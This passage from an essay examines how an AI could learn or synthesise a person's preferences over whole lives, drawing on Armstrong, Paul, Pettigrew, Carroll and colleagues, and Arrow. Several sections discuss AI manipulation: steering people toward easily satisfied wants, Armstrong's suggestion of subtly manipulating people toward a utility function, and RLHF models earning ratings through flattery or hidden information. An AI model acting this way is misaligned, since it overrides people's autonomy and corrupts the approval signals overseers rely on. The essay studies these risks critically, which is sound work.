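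Another reader asked what to do about someone who prefers an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow. Armstrong saw this as a preference that depends on circumstances. The reader replied that if we can so easily overlook a condition on a choice of fruit, we may be overlooking others that matter more.

Letting the same AI ask the questions and act on the answers is also risky. If it is trying to maximise a utility function it is still learning, it has a reason to steer Anna towards wants that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong believes there are ways to remove this incentive, and his agenda depends on them.

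### Turning comparisons into numbers

Armstrong first defined a partial preference as a contrast between two values of one feature. This couldn't express even "the more people smile, the better the world is", which ranks many worlds in a row. In *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, he therefore used a preorder, an ordering that is transitive but needn't compare every pair. In the simplest case the preorder consists of separate chains. If the worlds in a chain are numbered from 0 for the worst to n for the best, then world k gets this utility:

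U = 2k − n

A chain of four worlds gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2. Any world the preference doesn't cover gets 0. For more complicated orderings, Armstrong chooses the numbers that preserve the ordering and make the steps between neighbouring worlds as equal as possible.

Readers found two problems with this. One reader imagined a chain of four worlds, A to D, and another of three, X to Z, so that D gets 3 and Z gets 2. The reader then added two copies of X that differ from it, and from each other, only in the position of a single atom, with a tiny preference among the three. The second chain now has five worlds, so Z rises to 4 and overtakes D, although nobody's opinion of Z or D has changed. Armstrong replied that every comparison within one partial preference should have the same strength, so the tiny preference among the copies belongs in a separate partial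 preference with a very low weight. The reader also suggested a formula that accounts for different strengths, which Armstrong liked.

The other problem is more serious for comparing lives. A reader imagined someone with one preference among good worlds (when everyone's needs are met, more social connection is better) and another among bad worlds (in extreme poverty, a social safety net is better). The construction gives each chain an average of 0, so it rates the good worlds no higher on average than the bad ones. Armstrong's answer was to add a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having all needs met, which works if the AI knows to ask for it.

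Armstrong later replaced the preorder with a simpler rule. In *Toy model piece #4*, a partial preference pairs each world with one that differs from it only in the relevant respect. Anna's preference about her family, for example, pairs every life near them with an otherwise identical life far away. He thought this was closer to what people have in mind.

Combining several partial preferences can also produce a ranking that contradicts one of them. The obvious method is to turn each preference into a utility function and add them up. Suppose Anna prefers Ryan's life to Mia's, and prefers both to Carl's. She also prefers Mia's life to two others that she has never compared with Ryan's. If each comparison gives the winner half a point and takes half a point from the loser, Ryan's life and Mia's both score 1. One more win against some other life would put Mia's ahead, even though Anna chose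 Ryan's the only time she compared the two directly.

In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, Armstrong has each preference pull two options towards a particular distance from each other. If a preference has weight w, it pulls the better option towards a utility w higher than the worse one. The AI then looks for the utilities that minimise the total mismatch. When each preference contains one comparison, this is the sum of

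w × (w − (U(better) − U(worse)))²

over all the preferences. With equal weights of 1 and Mia's life fixed at 0, Ryan's life gets 2/3, Carl's gets −2/3, and the other two get −1. Ryan's life now comes out ahead of Mia's, however many other lives Mia's has beaten.

We can apply the same formula to circular preferences. Suppose Anna prefers Ryan's life to Mia's, Mia's to Carl's, and Carl's to Ryan's. If the three preferences are equally strong, all three lives get the same utility. If the first has a weight of 3 and the other two have a weight of 1, Ryan's life comes first, Carl's second and Mia's last, with about 1.14 between each life and the next. This overrules both of her weaker preferences, although another ordering would have kept one of them. When the circle lies inside a single partial preference, Armstrong gives all its members the same utility. In both cases the AI gets consistent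 numbers, but Anna might reasonably say that they leave out something she meant.

### Four lives and a missing weight

In the example of the job abroad, suppose the worst life, short and far from family, has a utility of 0. Armstrong's method adds the weight of a longer life to both long lives, and the weight of being near family to both lives near family. The table shows the results for two sets of weights.

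| Life | Longer life 1, near family 4 | Longer life 3, near family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long and near | 5 | 5 |
| Long and far | 1 | 3 |
| Short and near | 4 | 2 |
| Short and far | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of weights fit Anna's two preferences perfectly, and so does every other set of positive weights. The best life always ranks first and the worst always ranks last, but the order of the two in the middle depends only on which weight is larger.

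According to Armstrong, the person's own mental exchange rate between preferences should ultimately determine how they combine. If Anna has an exchange rate that she has never put into words, the AI would be completing her preferences with something of hers. If she doesn't have one, the AI has to estimate the weights from how strongly she feels about length of life and about her family separately. Those feelings are rather weak evidence about a choice between the two, and their strength depends on the examples used, since she would presumably feel more strongly about ten extra years than about one.

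If the AI doesn't know how the weights compare and sets them equal, the two middle lives get the same utility. This treats Anna as indifferent when she actually has no view. We could tell the difference by improving one option slightly, perhaps by adding a week's holiday every year to the long life far away. If she were indifferent, the holiday should make her prefer that life, so if she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent.

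The problem is worse when a preference is missing altogether. Suppose the AI knows that Anna prefers a longer life but has never asked whether she wants to live near her family. Lives near her family and lives far away then form two groups that the AI can't compare. Armstrong's convention gives unconnected groups the same average utility. The AI would therefore conclude that distance from her family doesn't matter to her, and would send her abroad if that added a week to her life.

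A version of this problem arose with the sorting robot, which sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins and has no preference between an egg on the conveyor belt and an egg anywhere else. The convention therefore gave eggs on some parts of the belt a higher utility than eggs on the floor, which Armstrong found very odd. These values disappeared only because he had also given the robot a meta-preference that nothing except the bins should matter. Anna might not have such a meta-preference, so an AI would do better to notice that two groups are unconnected and ask her about them.

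The table also assumes that extra years are worth the same to Anna wherever she lives. She may want a long life mainly to spend it with her family, and if so, extra years abroad are worth much less to her. An AI could record a separate preference about length of life for each place, but it would first have to learn that the distinction matters.

Armstrong designed the method to be adequate rather than elegant, and hoped that its arbitrary choices would not matter much as long as the result avoided disasters. He argues that a strong general preference, such as "don't kill everyone", would pull the utility function away from terrible outcomes even if the AI handled many details badly. In the same way, any positive weights would keep Anna from the short life far away. This is a good reason to think the method could rule out very bad futures, but it doesn't help much with the job abroad.

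### Readers' objections to the agenda

One reader couldn't see how an AI would extend a partial preference to all possible worlds. He valued the existence of positive conscious experiences, but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. He thought this was a very hard philosophical problem that standard machine learning couldn't solve, and that we might first need to understand what people do when they do philosophy, and then teach that to an AI.

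Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not do the task yet. But he thought the problem belonged to an earlier step, working out what the person's concepts refer to. He also wasn't sure that an AI needs to extend partial preferences to all worlds before combining them.

Moving the problem to an earlier step doesn't make it easier. For that step, Armstrong suggests using a concept's web of connotations, meaning the other things that usually go with it. People who want "natural" products often also want them to be healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those wishes still make sense in a world where "natural" no longer does. For Anna, living near her family might mean eating with them often and being there when someone is ill. If she could one day talk every evening to a lifelike image of her mother from another continent, only some of these connotations would hold. The sorting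 robot has the same problem with a purple object that has twenty flat faces. It classifies the object as a cube because it gives more weight to sharp edges than to overall shape, but Armstrong says another robot could classify it as an egg. If Anna has never thought about lifelike images, the AI may have to extend her concept in a way she neither chose nor ruled out.

Armstrong would therefore give less weight to preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations, and perhaps have the AI avoid such situations. This makes mistakes less likely, but it may also keep people away from futures they would have liked.

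Another reader argued that the finished utility function exists in the AI's model of a person, not in the person. People are clusters of atoms, he said, and have preferences only under some way of describing them. Once we have chosen a way of modelling people and a method of learning, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its result against. He found this liberating, because the task becomes modelling people as they want to be modelled.

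Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was one reason he writes about synthesising a utility function instead of learning one. He suggested saying that people don't have *consistent* preferences, so the AI looks for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties.

This leaves people's own judgement as the main test. Anna could look at the ranking the AI has built and say whether it seems right. Armstrong allows for this kind of check, since he wants people to ask whether the overall result is good by standards that are hard to build into the method. But he also expects that people would tend to reject any machine's account of what they really want, simply because a machine imposed it. One remedy he mentions is to involve them in building the utility function. If we are confident the function is fairly safe, he adds, we might also want the AI to subtly manipulate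 people's preferences towards it.

A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI less, and suggested letting them change the function whenever they wanted. Also, if the AI has nudged Anna towards its ranking, we can no longer use her approval to judge whether the ranking was good. Involving her in the construction is clearly the better way to avoid inventing preferences, even though her answers may then change as she goes along.

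### Leaving the gap open

An AI could also refuse to choose a single set of weights. Economists have studied incomplete preferences since at least 1962, when Robert Aumann published a paper on them. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) describes how to represent such preferences with a set of utility functions. One option is at least as good as another if and only if every function gives it at least as high a utility. With finitely many basic outcomes, such a set exists for any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the expected utility axioms other than completeness.

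Suppose Anna's set contains the two functions in the table and every mixture of them. All of them rank the long life near her family first and the short life far away last. They disagree about the order of the other two lives, so those stay unranked. The extra holiday adds 0.1 to the long life far away, but the functions still disagree. A set of functions can therefore represent the difference between having no view and being indifferent, which a single function can't.

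Danan notes, however, that options may be unranked either because a person's own preferences don't rank them or because a planner doesn't know enough about her preferences to do so. The set can represent either case, and an AI that sees only the set can't tell which. If Anna has a view the AI hasn't discovered, it should ask her, but if she has none, the same question may lead her to form one.

If the AI acts only where all the functions agree, it will never steer Anna into the short life far away, and it will leave the decision about the job to her. How much this protects her depends on how wide the set of functions is. If it includes every possible positive weight, the AI will hardly ever act, because most real options are better in some respects and worse in others. A narrower set lets the AI do more, but someone has to decide which weights to leave out, and that decision may invent some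 of her preferences, which the set was supposed to prevent.

Doing nothing can also decide the outcome. If Anna can't decide and the job offer expires on Friday, she will stay near her family. One rule that always gives an answer is to judge each life by the lowest utility that any function assigns it. The long life far away then gets 1 and the short life near her family gets 2, so the AI would tell her to stay.

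A coin toss between the two lives has an expected utility of 2.5 under both functions and every mixture of them. The cautious rule therefore ranks the coin toss above getting either life for certain. This violates the independence axiom, because adding a chance of the worse life shouldn't be an improvement. Danan is mainly concerned with combining the preferences of many people, and proves that under some fairly natural conditions no rule can satisfy both completeness and independence. He suggests that the planner first look for agreement among the functions, and use a less coherent rule only when there is none.

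An adviser could use the same two stages and tell Anna which one a recommendation came from. Saying that an option is best under every interpretation of what she has told the adviser makes a much stronger claim than saying that the adviser had to pick and so chose cautiously.

Armstrong wants a single function because utility functions seem more stable than other kinds of preference when an AI modifies itself, and are easier to transfer from one AI or situation to another. At least one reader of his agenda remained unconvinced that a utility function was the right kind of object. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the related worry that utility functions neglect values with no common measure. A reader of *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* pointed to CP-nets, which record what someone prefers "other things being equal" without converting it into utilities. That would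 preserve exactly what Anna said but leave the question about the job unanswered.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

For a small enough problem, researchers have estimated the missing weights by asking people. Far more Americans need organs than there are donors, so any allocation rule has to balance several goals. Earlier studies often asked people which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that this confuses means and ends. They asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems, then used a computer to find a policy that would produce the results people wanted.

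Each option described six results: years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the average distance a heart travels, and the share of waiting patients who get a transplant, given for all patients, for socio-economically disadvantaged patients and for biologically disadvantaged patients. In one comparison, the second system had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and gained 0.7 more years of life per donor, but gave 55 fewer transplants a year to patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either system or answer "too close to call".

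The researchers assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six results. Their program begins with all possible weights and uses each answer to rule some out. If Anna said she preferred the short life near her family to the long one far away, the same method would rule out every pair of weights in which length of life counts for more. The program picks questions that divide the remaining weights well, and later switches to a slower procedure that is guaranteed to come close to the true weights if the person answers without errors.

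The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, needed 39.8 comparisons on average, with a range from 17 to 74. These were their average weights:

| Result | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant | 0.12 |
| Share among biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 |
| Share among socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 |
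| Distance travelled | 0.04 |

To test the weights, the researchers asked each person ten more questions. The learned utility functions predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% when "too close to call" answers were excluded. Most errors were in close comparisons. When the researchers accepted predictions that were wrong by no more than 0.1 on the utility scale, accuracy rose to 91.2%. Thirteen participants had also explained their answers in words. The utility functions predicted 82.3% of this group's answers, while language models given the explanations predicted at most 79.2%.

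These are good results for so few questions, but the study excluded people who gave up, which they did after about eight comparisons on average. The researchers also used the average weights to design an allocation policy. In simulations, it achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American policy. Both figures use the learned weights to measure utility, so they aren't independent evidence that people would prefer the new policy.

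Zilberstein and colleagues assume that every participant already has a true set of weights. When someone answers "too close to call", their program treats the two systems as about equally good. But someone who felt unable to compare deaths on the waiting list with fairness to disadvantaged patients would have had to give the same answer. So the method resolves the researchers' uncertainty about what a person wants, but it can't represent preferences that are only partly formed.

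Whole lives are harder partly because they have more features. If the number of questions grew in proportion to the number of features, the 126 aspects of life that Benjamin and colleagues studied would take about 840 comparisons per person. The number could be much higher, because the maximum that the researchers guarantee grows with at least the square of the number of features. Experts had also chosen the six results in advance, and everyone could agree on which direction was better for each. Nobody can draw up a list like that for Anna's life, because people disagree about whether having children, touring with a band or leading a congregation makes a life better.

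A weighted sum is also less plausible for a life. Fewer deaths on a waiting list may be worth about the same however far the hearts travel, but the value of ten more years depends on Anna's health and on who is there to share them. Six yes-or-no features make 64 possible lives, and thirty make more than a billion. If the features can interact in any way, each of those lives could need its own utility. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that even if we know that more of every feature is better, finding the best outcome for just two people can take an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of features. To learn about Anna's preferences from a reasonable number of questions, an AI therefore has to assume some structure in them, and where she has never made the relevant comparison, the answer will depend partly on that structure.

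## Which self should decide if a life changes the person living it?

An AI could know all of Anna's preferences and their exact weights, but some of the lives she could choose would change those preferences. Suppose that at 35 Anna doesn't want children. She values her sleep and her evenings with friends and doesn't want to give them up. But if she had a child, she would come to prefer life as a parent, and if she didn't, she would remain glad that she hadn't.

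The philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a similar decision in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). He writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He would dislike having less time for his friends, but he has watched some of them become parents and start to value time with their children more than time with him. His own values might change in the same way, so he wants to know which values he should use to decide.

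### What someone can know before the change

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that such experiences cause two separate problems. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can only find out what it is like by having it. It is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. For most people, having a first child is both.

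*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) applies this to the usual way of deciding whether to have a child, in which people imagine what it would be like and compare that with a childless life.

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome.
2. When she decides in the usual way, the outcome that matters most is what it will be like for her to have her own child.
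3. She can't know this in advance. Paul compares her to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary leaves the room, she can't know what seeing red is like, or whether it will delight or terrify her.
4. So she can't give the outcome even a rough value, and on this basis it isn't rational either to have a child or to remain childless.

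This conclusion applies only to decisions people make by imagining the outcomes and assigning values to them. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul's statement that the decision to have a child can be rational if people don't make it that way. They could decide on other grounds, as farmers once did when they needed more workers. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) repeats a reply first made in 2013, that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child. This reply conflicts with Paul's position only if that rational decision depends on imagining what parenthood would be like.

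One objection is that Anna could ask parents. Paul replies that nobody can learn what Vegemite tastes like from a description, and that having a child is at least as new an experience. Even hearing that Vegemite is "delicious" wouldn't tell someone how intense the pleasure is. But people can often tell how good or bad something is without knowing what it is like. Anna has never had a kidney stone, but her patients agree that they are terrible, which gives her an excellent reason to avoid one. Parenthood is harder to judge mainly because parents disagree more than patients with kidney stones do.

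Anna could also rely on statistics. Many of the studies Paul cites found that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives than people without children, though the results were mixed. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because of the averages. Paul finds this bizarre, since Sally's own feelings no longer matter to her decision. A compromise would be to start from the average and adjust it for what Sally is like. In 2015 Paul thought there was too little evidence to do this for individuals. An AI might eventually provide that evidence, although personal details barely helped GPT-5.4 predict which lives people would choose.

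Better predictions would solve only the first of Paul's two problems. Even if Anna knew exactly how parenthood would feel, she would still have to decide whether to judge it by her current preferences or by the ones she would have as a parent.

### Weighing present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves and taking a weighted average of their utilities. Anna should use her current beliefs, since they already reflect what she has learned. But if she used only her current utilities, her other selves could complain that she had ignored what they want.

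He illustrates the rule with Aneri, who has to choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She expects police work to make her value conformity more. We can use his numbers for Anna.

| | Life as a parent | Childless life |
|---|---|---|
| Anna now | 3 | 5 |
| Anna later, if she has a child | 10 | 1 |
| Anna later, if she doesn't | 3 | 5 |

The rule judges each life by the selves who would live it. If we ignore Anna's past, give her present self a weight of w and give her later self the rest, then:

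life as a parent = 3w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 7w

childless life = 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5

So Anna should have a child if w is less than 5/7, or about 0.71. If the two selves count equally, life as a parent scores 6.5 and a childless life scores 5. If her present self has a weight of 0.8, life as a parent scores only 4.4. The calculation leaves out the 1 that Anna the parent gives to a childless life, because that self exists only if Anna has a child.

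The same method can handle some of the uncertainty Paul describes. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 70% chance that she would value parenthood at 10 and a 30% chance that she would value it at 2. Her later self's expected utility is 7.6, and she should have a child only if w is less than about 0.57. Paul would deny that Anna can reasonably come up with such numbers, but anyone who thinks parents' reports are informative will find the numbers rough but usable.

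The weights are harder to justify. If every remaining year of Anna's life counted equally, her preferences this year would hardly matter, and she would have a strong reason to choose any life that would make her love it, even life in a sect she now finds repellent. Giving less weight to later selves who have less in common with her would mean that the more a choice changed her, the less her later satisfaction would count. Past selves are similarly hard to weight. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but now wants only to study physics. If her past years had enough weight, she would have to join a band anyway.

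The utilities also have to be on the same scale, and choices can't show whether they are, just as they can't for two different people. If we halved both numbers for Anna the parent, to 5 and 0.5, life as a parent would score 5 − 2w, so it would lose whenever we gave her present self any weight.

The verdict can even depend on how much detail Anna includes when she describes the outcomes. Pettigrew shows this with two friends choosing a film, but it also applies to two selves. Suppose a younger Anna valued raising an introvert at 3 and an extrovert at −5, and was 75% sure that her child would be an introvert. The present Anna has the opposite tastes and is 75% sure that the child would be an extrovert. Each of them values having a child at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, so the average is 1. But if we average their utilities for each kind of child separately, each kind gets −1. If staying childless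 is worth 0, having a child is better than staying childless on the first calculation and worse on the second.

Pettigrew's remedy is to describe the options in so much detail that no further fact would change any self's utilities. An AI using his rule would therefore need to know everything that all of Anna's past, present and possible future selves care about.

Asking whether Anna will be glad afterwards would be simpler but risky, as Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but that hardly seems a reason to conceive now.

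### When an AI causes the change

An AI could give Anna reasons to be glad in the same way. Pettigrew discusses a worry that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. One test of a nudge's legitimacy is whether the person nudged approves of it afterwards. But if the nudge led her into an experience that changed her values, she may approve only because of that change.

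*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In standard reinforcement learning, an AI's actions change the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. In the paper's model, the actions can also change a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can score well under one function and badly under another.

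In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and gives seeing them a reward of −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives seeing them a reward of 100. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at every step, and Bob scores each step by his preferences at the time, the AI gets −100, then 100, then 100, so its total reward is positive from the third step on. No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions.

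The same thing happens to Anna if we treat the numbers in her table as yearly scores. Suppose an AI persuades her to have a child, and she judges the first year by her old preferences. That year scores 3 instead of 5, but every later year scores 10 instead of 5. After two years, her total is 13, compared with 10 if the AI hadn't persuaded her. So the AI has a reason to persuade her even if she has asked it not to.

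Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count.

| Rule | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | The AI may stop her from changing her mind |
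| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her develop better ones, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | The AI may be able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Influence that works immediately still pays, and the AI can't plan |
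| Privileged reward | One set that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

Existing methods resemble several of these rules. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. RLHF can resemble final reward because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward.

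Relying on someone's initial preferences can stop them from changing their mind, even though it sounds like a safe way to prevent manipulation. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and will bring him back if he starts to have doubts. The rule can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it.

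Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where a change of preferences is permanent, an AI that maximises real-time reward will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the new preferences allow a sufficiently higher average reward. Planning less far ahead rules out slow persuasion, but clickbait earns reward immediately, and an AI that ignores the future won't account for the trust it loses.

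The last rule, unambiguous desirability, is the most cautious. The AI may act only in ways that every possible Anna rates at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these, it must pick one that can't be improved for one Anna without making it worse for another. It could help her find a job without night shifts if every Anna wanted one. But if she would have stayed childless without the AI's influence, it can't encourage her to have a child, because present Anna would rate the result lower.

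This rule can block changes that people want. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and considers joking a waste of time, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He could probably achieve this by spending more time with his friend Gail. If he asked an AI to arrange that, the rule might forbid it, because his present preferences give evenings of joking a low score. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express meta-preferences like his.

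Carroll and colleagues also point out that no one can identify the right rule from the mathematics alone, since a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose Bob hates exercise until he is fit and loves it afterwards. Many people would then want the AI to push him a little. They suspect there may be no definitive notion of the best behaviour when preferences change, but remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without such a notion.

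### Governing how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think that we should aim to govern an AI's influence, since we can't prevent it. They assume that preferences are layered, change over time and take shape through interaction, including the wording of questions. The layers are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Anna may want to sleep late, aim for a promotion, think of herself as a good daughter and care about kindness, all at once.

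In the model, a person's preferences and beliefs change together with the world, depending on what the AI does and how its designers set up the interaction. The AI tries to increase its estimate of her wellbeing over the whole period, subject to five constraints.

| Constraint | What the AI must do | What someone must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the layers within a limit | What each layer recommends, and how much conflict is acceptable |
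| Reflective endorsement | Lead to a course of events that she won't reject at the end | When the end is, and which alternatives count |
| Bounded influence | Keep changes in her preferences small and slow | How to measure change, and what to compare it with |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making her factual errors worse | Which beliefs affect her preferences, and what the evidence shows |
| Empowerment | Keep her options open when her preferences are unclear | Which options matter |

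Epistemic integrity comes closest to working without knowledge of what Anna wants. An AI can avoid telling her that all parents are happy without knowing whether she should become a parent. But if Paul is right, the belief that matters most to her decision is about what having her own child will be like, and the AI has no good evidence to check that belief against.

Reflective endorsement has the same main weakness as final reward. Anna will endorse either life once she has lived it, so the constraint allows both. Bob the conspiracy theorist will likewise endorse what the AI did to him. For other people, the constraint may allow neither option. Pettigrew's Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had.

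Bounded influence is meant to stop an AI from producing such endorsement by manipulation. At each step, the AI compares the preferences it expects Anna to have with those it would expect under a baseline policy. The difference must stay below one limit at every step, and the sum of the differences must stay below another. For example, we could represent her preferences by the value she gives to parenthood, which would stay at 3 under the baseline but rise to 10 if the AI persuaded her. The difference would be 7 each year, so the sum would reach 70 after ten years, even though she changed her mind only once. If the baseline is a life in which her sister would have persuaded her anyway, the difference could be 0.

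The formula also compares only averages, so it can miss some influence. If the AI had an equal chance of moving Anna's 3 up to 6 or down to 0, her expected value would still be 3, and the formula would show no influence. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would fix this, but someone would still have to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say the choice depends on culture and context. They add that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Deciding when they do requires judging which preferences deserve protection.

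Applying the inner coherence constraint requires similar judgements. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works to support a family but works so much that the family suffers. They suggest revising the goal to fit the deeper commitment, which is sensible if the commitment is the deeper one. But an AI could also reduce the conflict by making the person care less about the family. If Anna's wish for sleep conflicts with a new wish for a child, the constraint doesn't determine which should take priority.

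Empowerment seems to favour waiting, because Anna can have a child later but can't undo having one. That reasoning works at 25, but if she waits into her forties, she may no longer be able to have a child. Rushton similarly points out that someone who decides in her early twenties never to risk a transformative experience will also have become a different person by middle age. To compare having a child at 40 with the freedom to move abroad at 50, the AI would need to know how much each option matters to Anna.

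Kanwal and Tran accept that alignment remains underdetermined without further judgements about which changes are improvements, and they leave the distance measures, limits and baseline open. Their constraints could still rule out some bad influence, such as lies or very rapid changes, before anyone knows which life is better for Anna, but they don't settle whether an AI should encourage her to have a child.

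They call the constraints "meta-preferences", but the designers choose them, not Anna. An AI could instead ask her what she would allow to change her mind about children, as in the first stage of Wei Dai's proposal. She might welcome a month looking after her sister's baby, but not a month of conversations with an AI whose owner sells nursery furniture. This would let her present self decide how she changes without fixing what she comes to want. It would work less well for Bob if the AI first asked him after he had become a conspiracy theorist, because he might rule out every source that disagreed with him.

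## Can different people's preferences over lives be combined?

Anna's present and future selves could disagree about whether she should have a child, and averaging their views required putting their utilities on one scale. Combining different people's preferences raises the same difficulty. An AI can often avoid it by helping each person separately, so that Anna stays in nursing while her neighbour Ben tours with a band. But people share towns, hospitals, taxes and often the same AI model, and some decisions about these favour one kind of life over another. If about one person in five disagrees with the majority about an average pair of lives, as the completed-life survey suggests, such conflicts will be common.

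### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe live in a town that can afford one new project. A music school would help people live like Mia, a community hall would help them live like Ryan, and free childcare would help them live like Carl. Anna, Ben and Chloe rank the three lives as follows.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Mia's | Ryan's | Carl's |
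| Ben | Ryan's | Carl's | Mia's |
| Chloe | Carl's | Mia's | Ryan's |

Anna and Chloe prefer Mia's life to Ryan's, Anna and Ben prefer Ryan's to Carl's, and Ben and Chloe prefer Carl's to Mia's. Each person's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences are circular. If the town votes in two rounds, whoever sets the order decides the result. If the first vote is between Mia's life and Ryan's, Mia's wins and then loses to Carl's. If the first vote is between Ryan's and Carl's, Ryan's wins and then loses to Mia's.

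The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014). In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that it isn't only a fault of majority voting. He considered every possible method for turning people's rankings into one overall ranking, and set five conditions:

- The method works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces an ordering, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
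- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second.

We could drop the first condition if people's preferences had a suitable pattern. For example, if an odd number of people were choosing a tax rate, and each liked a rate less the further it was from their favourite, majority voting would never rank the rates in a circle. Preferences over lives are unlikely to have such a pattern, because lives differ in too many ways. Dropping the last condition allows scoring methods, but then whether Mia's life ranks above Ryan's can depend on people's views about a third life.

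The methods Arrow studied also use only rankings, which don't show how strongly a person prefers one life to another. Chloe may barely care about the difference between Mia's life and Ryan's, while Ben would be miserable with any life but Ryan's. Arrow left out how strong preferences are because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, even if someone could measure both.

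### How much more one person wants something

Suppose a hundred people have to choose between life A and life B for everyone. Sixty prefer A by 1 unit and forty prefer B by 10 units.

| Life | Utility for each of the 60 | Utility for each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 940 |

A majority prefers A, but B has the higher total utility, because the forty together gain 400 units from B and the sixty together lose only 60. If we rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, each person's preference counts for 1, and A wins by 60 to 40.

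As with Anna's present and future selves, people's choices can't show whether their utilities are on the same scale, so we can't use those choices to determine which answer is right. The forty people's 10 units might represent a desperate need for life B, or an ordinary preference measured in smaller units.

The argument for rescaling is that it gives everyone equal influence, so nobody gains power by having, or claiming to have, enormous utilities. But equal influence may be unfair when people have different amounts at stake. If the choice between A and B makes little difference to the sixty but decides whether the forty live in agony or in health, range rescaling still treats the two groups' stakes as equal.

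The result of range rescaling also depends on which options we include. Suppose we add life C and everyone gives it a utility of 0. The sixty now have a range of 10, from C to A, so each person's preference for A over B shrinks to 0.1. The forty already gave A a 0, so each person's preference for B over A still counts for 1. B now wins by 40 to 6, even though C could not have won and nobody changed their mind about A or B.

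Variance rescaling is meant to be less sensitive to extremes. It divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they are spread over some reference set of lives. But someone has to choose how common each life is in that set. If C makes up 0.1% of it and A and B share the rest equally, A wins by about 103 to 80. If C makes up 1%, B wins by 80 to 56. An AI using this method could therefore reverse its decision about the town because someone revised an estimate of how many people live in misery.

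### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that some plausible assumptions lead to adding utilities. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses the result into a single theorem. For an AI that decides on behalf of a group, the assumptions are:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
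2. The AI's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
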